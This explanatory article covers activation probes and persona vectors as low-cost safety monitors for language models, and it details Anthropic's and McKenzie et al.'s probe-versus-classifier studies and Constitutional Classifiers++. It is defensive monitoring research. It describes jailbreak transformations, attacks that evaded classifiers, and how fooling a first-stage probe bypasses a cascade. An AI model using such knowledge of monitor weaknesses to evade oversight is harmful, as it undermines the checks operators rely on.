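# Activation probes and persona vectors as low-cost monitors and data screens for language models

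## How probes, persona vectors and text classifiers work, and how they are scored

Activation probes and persona vectors are methods for monitoring a language model using the numbers it computes internally, rather than its input and output text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that represents a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter.

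Their main advantage is low cost. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people wants to check every exchange for misuse, but having a second language model read everything is expensive. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25 percent. A probe costs almost nothing to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes against cyber misuse into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Researchers have also tried probes and persona vectors for detecting lying and sabotage and for screening training data. How much accuracy is lost by using these cheaper methods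 remains an open question in each case.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, then passes all the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

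$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^l$ that of the feed-forward part. After the last layer the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) monitored Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers long. In that model, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations, or about 655 million numbers. Most monitoring work uses a single layer, often near the middle. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 after comparing layers on their training data.

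These lists are useful because they include information about context. The token "launder" starts from the same list in every sentence, but by the middle layers attention has mixed in information from neighbouring tokens, so its activation in a sentence about laundering shirts can differ from its activation in one about laundering money.

### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

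$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation $x$, and $w \cdot x$ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The number $b$ shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

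Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. They run harmful and harmless texts through the model, store the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. To do this, they minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(score) for a harmful text and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

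Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The first rises when a text asks for something harmful, and also when it uses technical vocabulary. The second rises only with technical vocabulary. Four labelled texts have these activations: plain and harmless (0, 1), technical and harmless (3, 4), plain and harmful (2, 1), technical and harmful (5, 4).

Training starts from $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, where every text scores 0.5. Each step moves the weights toward the activations of harmful texts that scored too low and away from those of harmless texts that scored too high, in proportion to the error. At the start all four errors are the same size, so the technical vocabulary cancels out and the first step puts weight only on the first number. With $w = (1, 0)$, the technical but harmless text scores $\sigma(3) = 0.95$, which is far too high, so the next step pushes the weight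 on the second number below zero. Further steps bring the two weights toward a ratio of 1 to −1, which in effect subtracts the technical vocabulary. At $w = (2, -2)$ both harmful texts total 2 and score 0.88, while both harmless texts total −2 and score 0.12.

The loss is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. But with 8,192 weights and a modest number of examples, a probe can often separate its training data perfectly by fitting chance patterns, so only its results on new texts are informative. A probe also picks up errors in its labels. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label their data, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for a "high-stakes" conversation.

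The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. They found that a linear classifier could separate the classes more easily at deeper layers.

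### Persona vectors as differences of averages

A persona vector takes no fitting at all. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated recipe that needs only the name and description of a trait. A pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, say flattering and unflattering answers, and compares the model's activations on the two sets of responses:

$$v = \text{average}(x \text{ with the trait}) - \text{average}(x \text{ without it})$$

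The same four activations can illustrate a persona vector if the label "harmful" is changed to "flattering". The two flattering responses average (3.5, 2.5) and the two unflattering ones average (1.5, 2.5), so the persona vector is their difference, (2, 0). To measure the trait in a new activation, one projects it onto the vector, which here means reading off the first number.

| Response | Activation | Probe score | Projection on the persona vector |
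|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, unflattering | (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Technical, unflattering | (3, 4) | 0.12 | 3 |
| Plain, flattering | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 2 |
| Technical, flattering | (5, 4) | 0.88 | 5 |

The persona vector is a worse detector than the probe because it scores the technical, unflattering response 3 and the plain, flattering one only 2. But adding the vector to the plain, unflattering activation (0, 1) gives (2, 1), which is the plain, flattering activation. Adding it to the technical, unflattering activation (3, 4) gives the technical, flattering one, (5, 4). Adding the probe's weights to (0, 1) gives (2, −1), which doesn't resemble any of the four activations. The probe's direction separates the groups better, while the persona vector, as the difference of averages, shows how activations change when the trait appears.

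Anthropic's researchers used that second property to test persona vectors. They added the vectors to a model's activations while it was writing, a technique they call steering, and the model's answers changed to match the trait. With the "evil" vector, for example, the model began to discuss unethical acts. The same property makes persona vectors a natural choice for calculating projection difference, which uses activations to estimate how far a training example would push a model toward a trait.

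The two directions can coincide. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the difference of averages is a special case of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, when the data scatter equally in all directions. That condition fails in the example, where the data scatter along the diagonal because vocabulary moves both numbers at once. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference uses only the centres of the two groups, while a trained probe uses every labelled activation and can separate groups that their averages separate badly. Some researchers also use "probe" for a classifier that keeps the difference of averages as $w$ and fits only $b$ from labels.

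### From one score per token to one per text

A text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations and so 1,000 possible scores, which have to be pooled because the operator makes a single decision about the text.

The simplest way to score a whole text is to average over its tokens. Because the probe is linear, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the totals afterwards, so a researcher can store one averaged list of activations per text for training. But averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. If ten tokens of a harmful passage total 3 each and the other 990 tokens total −1 each, the average is −0.96 and the text scores 0.28, well within the harmless range. Taking the maximum total instead gives 3, for a score of 0.95. With the maximum, though, a single misfiring token can get a harmless text flagged. If one harmless token in a thousand misfires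 at random, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one misfire.

Cunningham and colleagues used a compromise for long prompts. They kept a running value, averaged it with each new token's score, and took the highest value it reached. Among tokens that score 0.1, a single token at 0.9 raises the running value to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.8. An attention probe instead learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. These weights can favor the wrong tokens. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the token "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

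Studies differ on which pooling method works best. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from plain or weighted averages and consistently poor results from the last token alone. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scored sentences for environmental, social and governance content, did best with the last token for environmental content and with the maximum for the other two. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token with them and took the maximum. This did worse than using the last token alone in every case it tabulated. Weights that work at one position may not work at others, so a pooling method needs to be tested together with the way the probe was trained. Google's designs for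 very long prompts refine these same few ideas.

### Text classifiers and the second pass

A text classifier is a separate model that takes the text itself as input. An input classifier takes the user's prompt, an output classifier takes the response, and an exchange classifier takes both. Some are general language models instructed to judge the text (prompted classifiers), and others are trained for the task. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a linear layer, then training the whole model on labelled texts. Like a linear probe, such a classifier ends in a weighted sum of activations, but the activations come from a second model, which has to process the entire text to produce them.

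A probe reuses activations that the monitored model must compute anyway to write its answer. McKenzie and colleagues estimated how much computation this saves. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. They estimated that an averaging probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the classifier needs about 16 trillion operations and the probe about 8 million, a ratio of roughly two million to one.

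These figures are estimated from formulas, not measured, and they exclude the compute used for training. They also assume that the probe takes the conversation exactly as the monitored model received it. Cunningham and colleagues tried a variant that appends a question to the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the end of the question. The monitored model has to process the extra tokens, which raises their estimated overhead from 0.1 percent of that model's own compute (an illustrative figure, as the real one is confidential) to 3 percent.

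A probe is also faster at checking responses. It can score each token while the model is still writing, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one pass of its own. But a probe's weights fit only one layer of one model, while a text classifier can judge text from any model, and a prompted one can take on a new task with a new instruction.

### Counting the mistakes

Every classifier described so far gives each text a score, and the operator flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share that are missed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

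AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table above, the persona vector scores the flattering response higher in three of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. The probe does so in all four, for an AUROC of 1.

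None of these measures depends on how common harmful exchanges are, and such exchanges are rare in deployment. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 90 percent recall catches 90 of them.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

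The last column is called precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful actions, computes it for any base rate $\pi$ (the share of cases that are harmful):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at these rates. Suppose 1 percent of the harmless exchanges, about 10,000, score higher than every harmful one, and the rest score lower than every harmful one. A harmful exchange then scores higher than a random harmless one 99 times in 100, so the AUROC is 0.99. But someone reading the exchanges from the highest score down would go through 10,000 harmless ones before reaching the first harmful one. AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent, while an operator can work only with the very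 lowest rates.

Real monitors show a milder version of the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but at a 1 percent false positive rate the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55 percent, so the weakness is not limited to probes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested activation monitors on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 on two datasets. With thresholds set for at most 5 percent false positives, they caught 64 and 72 percent of cases, below the 80 percent the study had required in advance. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.88 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent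 of cases were attacks. If only 0.1 percent were attacks, just 4 in 1,000 alerts would be correct.

Researchers have therefore turned to measures that cover only low false positive rates. Recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually 1 percent, is easy to understand but noisy, because with 1,000 harmless test texts the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues preferred a log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) adopted the same measure and range. Even a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 false alarms per million harmless texts.

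The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Cunningham and colleagues included a benchmark full of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and they expected far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that the mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the rarity of attacks did. Two classifiers' false positive rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same texts.

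### Cascades

McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither their probes nor most of the text classifiers they tried could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. A false alarm is much less of a problem if its only consequence is a closer look. In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores everything and passes some cases on to an expensive one:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{first-stage cost} + \text{escalated share} \times \text{second-stage cost}$$

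Cunningham and colleagues count only harmless texts in the escalated share because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of traffic. If the probe uses 0.1 percent of the monitored model's compute, their illustrative figure, and the second stage uses as much as the model itself, then escalating 1 percent of exchanges brings the total to 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.1 percent of the model's compute. Escalating 10 percent brings it to 10.1 percent. At that rate, a probe that used less compute would save at most 0.1 percentage points, while a more selective one could save up to 10.

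A probe with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate escalates about 10,090 of the million exchanges. If the second stage has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms remain, along with 81 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a harmless text that a probe wrongly flags may well be hard for any classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, which they attributed to uncorrelated errors.

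The operator can also choose which cases to escalate. Cunningham and colleagues escalated everything that scored above a threshold and treated the rest as harmless. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, used the probe's classification at both extremes, and sent only the middle band to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues also escalated the uncertain middle, but then averaged the scores from the two stages. The same cost formula applies to all three designs. In each of them, the second stage cannot catch a harmful text that the probe has scored as clearly harmless, so an attacker who learns to fool the probe can bypass the stronger model.

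## The 2025 experiments that compared probes with classifiers by size and cost

In June 2025, two groups published studies comparing probes with text classifiers of several sizes on the same texts. Their results show roughly how large a classifier a probe can replace. Cunningham and colleagues, in a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, looked for requests about biological weapons, while McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations. Both groups measured accuracy on test sets but only estimated costs, and neither ran its probes on live traffic.

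### Anthropic's data and baselines

Earlier that year, Anthropic had introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard in which one trained model checks the user's prompt and another checks the response. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to replace only the prompt classifier with something that needs less compute. A prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation. Prompts also make up the vast majority of the tokens processed.

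The researchers used about 70,000 prompts for training, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of the prompts from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then disguised the prompts with "transformations", which put them into jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers, or added a "pre-fill", the beginning of an answer that the model is supposed to continue.

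About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions altered by a mixture of transformations, some found in the training data and some not. The other 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers had written to attack the original Constitutional Classifiers and that had drawn a harmful response from the model. The harmless prompts included OR-bench, a benchmark of innocent prompts that look dangerous. The measure was log-space AUROC, which covers only low false positive rates.

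The guarded model was the largest in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The baselines were four smaller models from the same family, each trained as a classifier on the same prompts.

### Three probes and a retrained layer

The mean probe is an ordinary averaging probe, with the usual weakness for short harmful passages in long prompts.

The moving-average probe keeps the same weights but applies them to every token separately. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, the running value $m_t$ and the final score are:

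$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad \text{final score} = \max_t m_t$$

If ordinary tokens each score $b$ and the $k$ tokens of a harmful passage each score $s$, the running value rises from $b$ to $s - (s-b)/2^k$ by the end of the passage. With $b = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, it reaches 0.875 after five harmful tokens, regardless of the prompt's length.

Using the maximum token score has two drawbacks. Scores for single tokens vary much more than average scores, so the researchers had to penalise large weights heavily during training to keep the scores stable. A maximum also cannot fall as a text gets longer, which became a serious problem when Kramár and colleagues tried the design on very long prompts.

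The suffix probe adds about 100 words of instructions to the end of the prompt. These tell the model to check the dialogue for information that enables biological harm, warn that such content may be disguised as fiction or hidden behind code words, and ask it not to be overzealous. The suffix ends with the start of an answer, cut off just before the verdict. The probe uses only the activation at the suffix's last token. Because the model is about to give its verdict there, attention has probably gathered the relevant information from the prompt, and the position is the same for every prompt.

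For the retrained layer, Cunningham and colleagues copied the guarded model's last layer and trained the copy to complete the same suffix with "harmful" or "not". The classifier shares every earlier layer with the guarded model, which stays unchanged. Training the guarded model itself to classify prompts could have side effects on its other tasks and would make the safeguard harder to patch.

| Method | Compute, as % of the guarded model's | Accuracy |
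|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1* | below the smallest classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1* | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25* | close to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 | rise with size |

The starred compute figures are illustrative because the true ones are confidential. The suffix has a fixed length, so its share of the compute should fall as prompts get longer. The retrained layer also needs the suffix. Its 4.25 percent is consistent with 3 percent for the suffix plus 1.25 percent for one layer out of 80, though Cunningham and colleagues don't give this breakdown.

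### What the ranking shows

The two probes that use the least compute have identical weights and differ only in pooling. One did worse than a classifier that uses 0.6 percent of the guarded model's compute, while the other did better than a classifier that uses 2 percent. The suffix probe did about as well as the moving-average probe, but its estimated compute was roughly 30 times as high, so it is hard to justify on these figures.

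Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that the retrained layer outperforms the classifier with a 25 percent compute overhead, but in their results the two perform at a similar level. The safer reading is that they are about equal, which still means the retrained layer uses much less compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. This may be partly because the information was already there for a single layer to use, since linear probes had earlier worked well right up to the final layer.

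The retrained classifiers looked much worse on data like their training data, where their loss was similar to that of much smaller models. Those smaller models were far less accurate on the real test. Cunningham and colleagues think a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar attacks. If so, a developer who compared classifiers only on held-out synthetic prompts would have underrated the retrained layer.

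### Why a cheap first stage can save more than tenfold

The researchers also tested each method as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier based on the largest model as the second stage. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer performed best. Each cut the cost more than tenfold compared with running the large classifier on every input, without significantly reducing accuracy. This saving is an estimate because it combines measured accuracy with the illustrative costs.

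Since the second stage costs as much as the guarded model, a tenfold saving leaves a total budget of 10 percent of that model's compute. Whatever the first stage doesn't use is available for escalation:

| First stage | Harmless prompts it can escalate on a 10% budget | On a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% classifier | 8% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 7% | 2% |
| Retrained last layer | 5.75% | 0.75% |
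| 9% classifier | 1% | none |

The retrained layer is more accurate than the moving-average probe, so it can escalate fewer cases. But on a 5 percent compute budget, running it leaves almost nothing for escalation, and below that level Cunningham and colleagues found that the moving-average probe was the best first stage. The 25 percent classifier could never reduce compute by more than a factor of four.

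Uncorrelated errors let some cascades do slightly better than the large classifier alone. Suppose the large classifier flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and catches 900 of 1,000 harmful ones. A probe with a very low threshold dismisses half of the harmless prompts and 1 percent of the harmful ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, adding the probe removes about 50 false alarms and loses about 9 catches. The operator can then lower the large classifier's threshold until there are 100 false alarms again. If this adds more than 9 catches, the cascade catches more harmful prompts than the classifier alone with the same number of false alarms. If the probe dismissed none of the 100 harmless prompts that the large classifier flags, it would remove no false alarms and the cascade would do no better than the classifier alone.

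Cunningham and colleagues note that the cascade can do worse than its first stage alone at high thresholds, when the first stage dismisses too much.

### What Anthropic left untested

All of these classifiers took only the prompt as input, not the response. A more serious limitation is that nobody attacked them directly, because the red-teamers had written their prompts against Claude 3.5 models with other classifiers and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

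The comparison may also be unfair to the small classifiers. The researchers trained the underlying models on data in proportion to their size, but a company planning to run a small model on all its traffic would train it for much longer, or train it to imitate a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could favor small separate models after all.

### High-stakes conversations on an open model

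In work presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, McKenzie and colleagues used open models, so other researchers can check the results and the costs. They call an interaction high-stakes if what the model says or does could have substantial real-world consequences. This covers misuse as well as, for example, requests for medical or investment advice. They chose the concept partly because high stakes are associated with pressure, and earlier research had found that models behave more deceptively under pressure.

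The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that a person in each situation might send. After removing ambiguous cases, they had about 8,000 messages. They used two steps because GPT-4o relied on a few words that gave away the stakes when it wrote messages directly. This only partly fixed the problem, since a classifier that just counts words still labeled 88.9 percent of the training data correctly.

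The test texts came from six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. GPT-4o also labelled these. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 87 percent of cases and with each other in 78 percent. Some of the remaining error is therefore due to the vagueness of "high-stakes" rather than a fault in the classifiers.

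The baselines were models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted all of them and also fine-tuned those with up to 12 billion. To stop prompted models from refusing, they gave each model two ready-made verdicts and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. They tried four prompt templates, and the choice of template mattered a lot for small models.

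### How accurate the probes were

The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the same model prompted to classify the text. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did better than the prompted model, with 0.887 against 0.877. A small model may follow the classification instructions poorly even when its activations contain the relevant information.

The probes on the 70-billion-parameter model beat every 1-billion-parameter classifier and performed about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, however, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B outperformed the probes, despite its lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running the probes at false positive rates of 20 to 40 percent, where they catch far more, and leaving the rest to a second stage.

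The probes scored above 0.99 on new synthetic messages, so distribution shift accounts for nearly all of their error on the six outside datasets. They did best on conversations between people and an assistant, scoring 0.95, and worst on the mental health posts, where almost every baseline did better. On those posts, the probes often flagged short remarks that lacked context, such as a question about a schedule.

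As few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned classifiers the same extra examples, so it isn't clear whether probes benefit more than text classifiers do.

Hand-written test prompts exposed some simple mistakes. A question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit counted as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language lowered the score, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people also scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. Still, the attention probe did far better on the test sets than a classifier that used only word statistics, so it had learned more than which words are alarming.

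### How much computation they saved

An attention probe uses twice as many operations per token as an averaging probe. An 8-billion-parameter classifier uses an estimated one million or so times as many operations as the attention probe, half the ratio for the averaging probe. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model uses about 8.5 million times as many as the attention probe.

The larger ratio depends on the prompted 70-billion-parameter model having to process the whole conversation again, because the classification prompt puts the conversation in a different format. McKenzie and colleagues point out that one could keep the original format and ask the classification question at the end, though they don't know how this would affect accuracy. Anthropic's suffix uses the same idea, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds only 3 percent to the guarded model's compute.

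McKenzie and colleagues' cascades sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a classifier. For the same accuracy, they typically used a third to a half as much computation as running the classifier on every case. Sending 40 percent of cases to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, worked as well as sending it all of them. Even the fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which was weaker than the probe, improved the result when combined with it. However, no cascade beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, though some came close with much less computation.

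The twofold or threefold saving is smaller than Anthropic's tenfold one partly because the test sets differed. Half of McKenzie and colleagues' texts were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the two groups met, and many cases near it were hard. In real traffic, nearly everything may be harmless, so the median case would be an ordinary harmless one and escalating it would waste money. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using their selection rule in deployment.

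### Where the two studies agree

Both groups found that a probe can match a text classifier considerably smaller than the guarded model. In Anthropic's tests, that classifier used 2 to 9 percent of the guarded model's compute. McKenzie and colleagues' classifiers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, were 11 to 17 percent of the guarded model's size. Part of the difference may come from how the groups measured performance, since Anthropic's measure covers only low false positive rates, where McKenzie and colleagues' probes also did worse relative to classifiers. Both groups also found that the strongest text classifier was more accurate than any probe, and that combining the two could improve on either. McKenzie and colleagues write that many of Anthropic's findings support their own.

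Averaging across tokens was the worst method for Anthropic and one of the best for McKenzie and colleagues, which differences in the texts may explain. A jailbreak can bury one dangerous request in a long prompt, while the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it. McKenzie and colleagues' texts were also fairly short, with a mean length of 23 to 804 tokens depending on the dataset. Irrelevant tokens can weaken an average even in short texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses McKenzie and colleagues' training data, left out the formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, because they made up 53 percent of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes.

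The compute estimates also differ widely. By McKenzie and colleagues' formula, an attention probe uses about a ten-millionth of the guarded model's compute, thousands of times less than Anthropic's illustrative 0.1 percent. The difference hardly affects a cascade's total compute, because escalation accounts for most of it.

Neither study shows how a probe fares against people trying to beat it. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand, but used them to find weaknesses, not to measure how often an attacker would succeed. Red-teamers did attack a production system with a linear probe as its first stage, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

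## The probe that screens conversations with Claude

Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but added 23.7 percent to compute costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless queries. In January 2026 the company announced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference. A linear probe in the new system scores every exchange, and a text classifier checks only those with high scores. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 percent to compute costs.

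Both systems guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers developed the new design in steps and had people attack each version, so we can separate the probe's effect from that of the other changes.

### From two classifiers to one

In further tests of the 2025 system, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that evaded its prompt and response classifiers, which each processed only one side of the conversation. These attacks also made the guarded model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find versions that degraded the answers less.

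They therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens along with all the earlier text. It can store its computations for that text instead of repeating them for every batch. The existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, could do this without special training. But a smaller model had previously handled the responses, so using a Haiku-sized one for them raised the safeguard's compute by 50 percent.

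The next version was a cascade of two text classifiers. A small internal model scored all the traffic and escalated about 10 percent of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the first model. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. The small first-stage model used about 77 percent of the remaining compute, because it still had to process every exchange. A probe could remove almost all of that first-stage compute.

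### Scoring a response before it is finished

For each token $t$, the new probe joins the activations from every layer of the guarded model into one long list and computes the usual weighted sum. This sum, before the sigmoid function is applied, is called a logit and written $z_t$.

When the probe used all layers, about 1.4 percent of recorded jailbreaks succeeded without triggering it. Every version with fewer layers did worse. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, had used a single layer.

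Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score a response as it is generated. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the scores for the shared opening toward 1 in the harmful exchange and toward 0 in the harmless one. The score that best fits both labels is 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

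Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging the logits over 16 tokens keeps the probe from flagging a response because it misfired on one token. If ordinary tokens have a logit of −3 and harmful ones a logit of 4, the average rises above zero only when at least seven of the 16 tokens are harmful.

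Second, they gave each position a weight $q_t$ that depends on its averaged logit. If $\ell_t$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at position $t$, the softmax-weighted loss is:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t q_t\,\ell_t, \qquad q_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the highest logit, while a very high one weights every position equally. The researchers set it to 1.

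Take an exchange with three averaged logits, −3, −3 and 4. The third position gets 99.8 percent of the weight:

| Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.09% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.09% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| **Plain average** | | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| **Weighted loss** | | 0.02 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are correct, with a low score for the opening and a high one for the harmful part. A plain average would still penalise the probe heavily for the opening, but the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is almost three times the plain average. This fits how the probe is used, since a single score above the threshold blocks the rest of the response.

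The weights have to depend on the sign of the logit as well as its size. If a logit of −3 received the same weight as a logit of 3, the two opening positions would together receive 42 percent of the total, and training would again penalise the probe for correctly scoring them as harmless.

When using the probe, the researchers replaced the sliding window with a running average like the one in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. This average requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers trained the probe with the sliding window and didn't try training it with the running average.

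Each change to the training reduced the number of attacks the probes let through, and using both reduced it the most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones. The new loss also beat two alternatives from the 2025 system, which relied on the highest score reached so far.

### Accuracy and cost of the probe alone

The researchers compared the probe, fitted to Claude Sonnet 4, with the two text classifiers from the earlier cascade on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small text classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. This result is stronger than that of the 2025 size comparison, where Anthropic's linear probes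 only matched classifiers much smaller than the guarded model.

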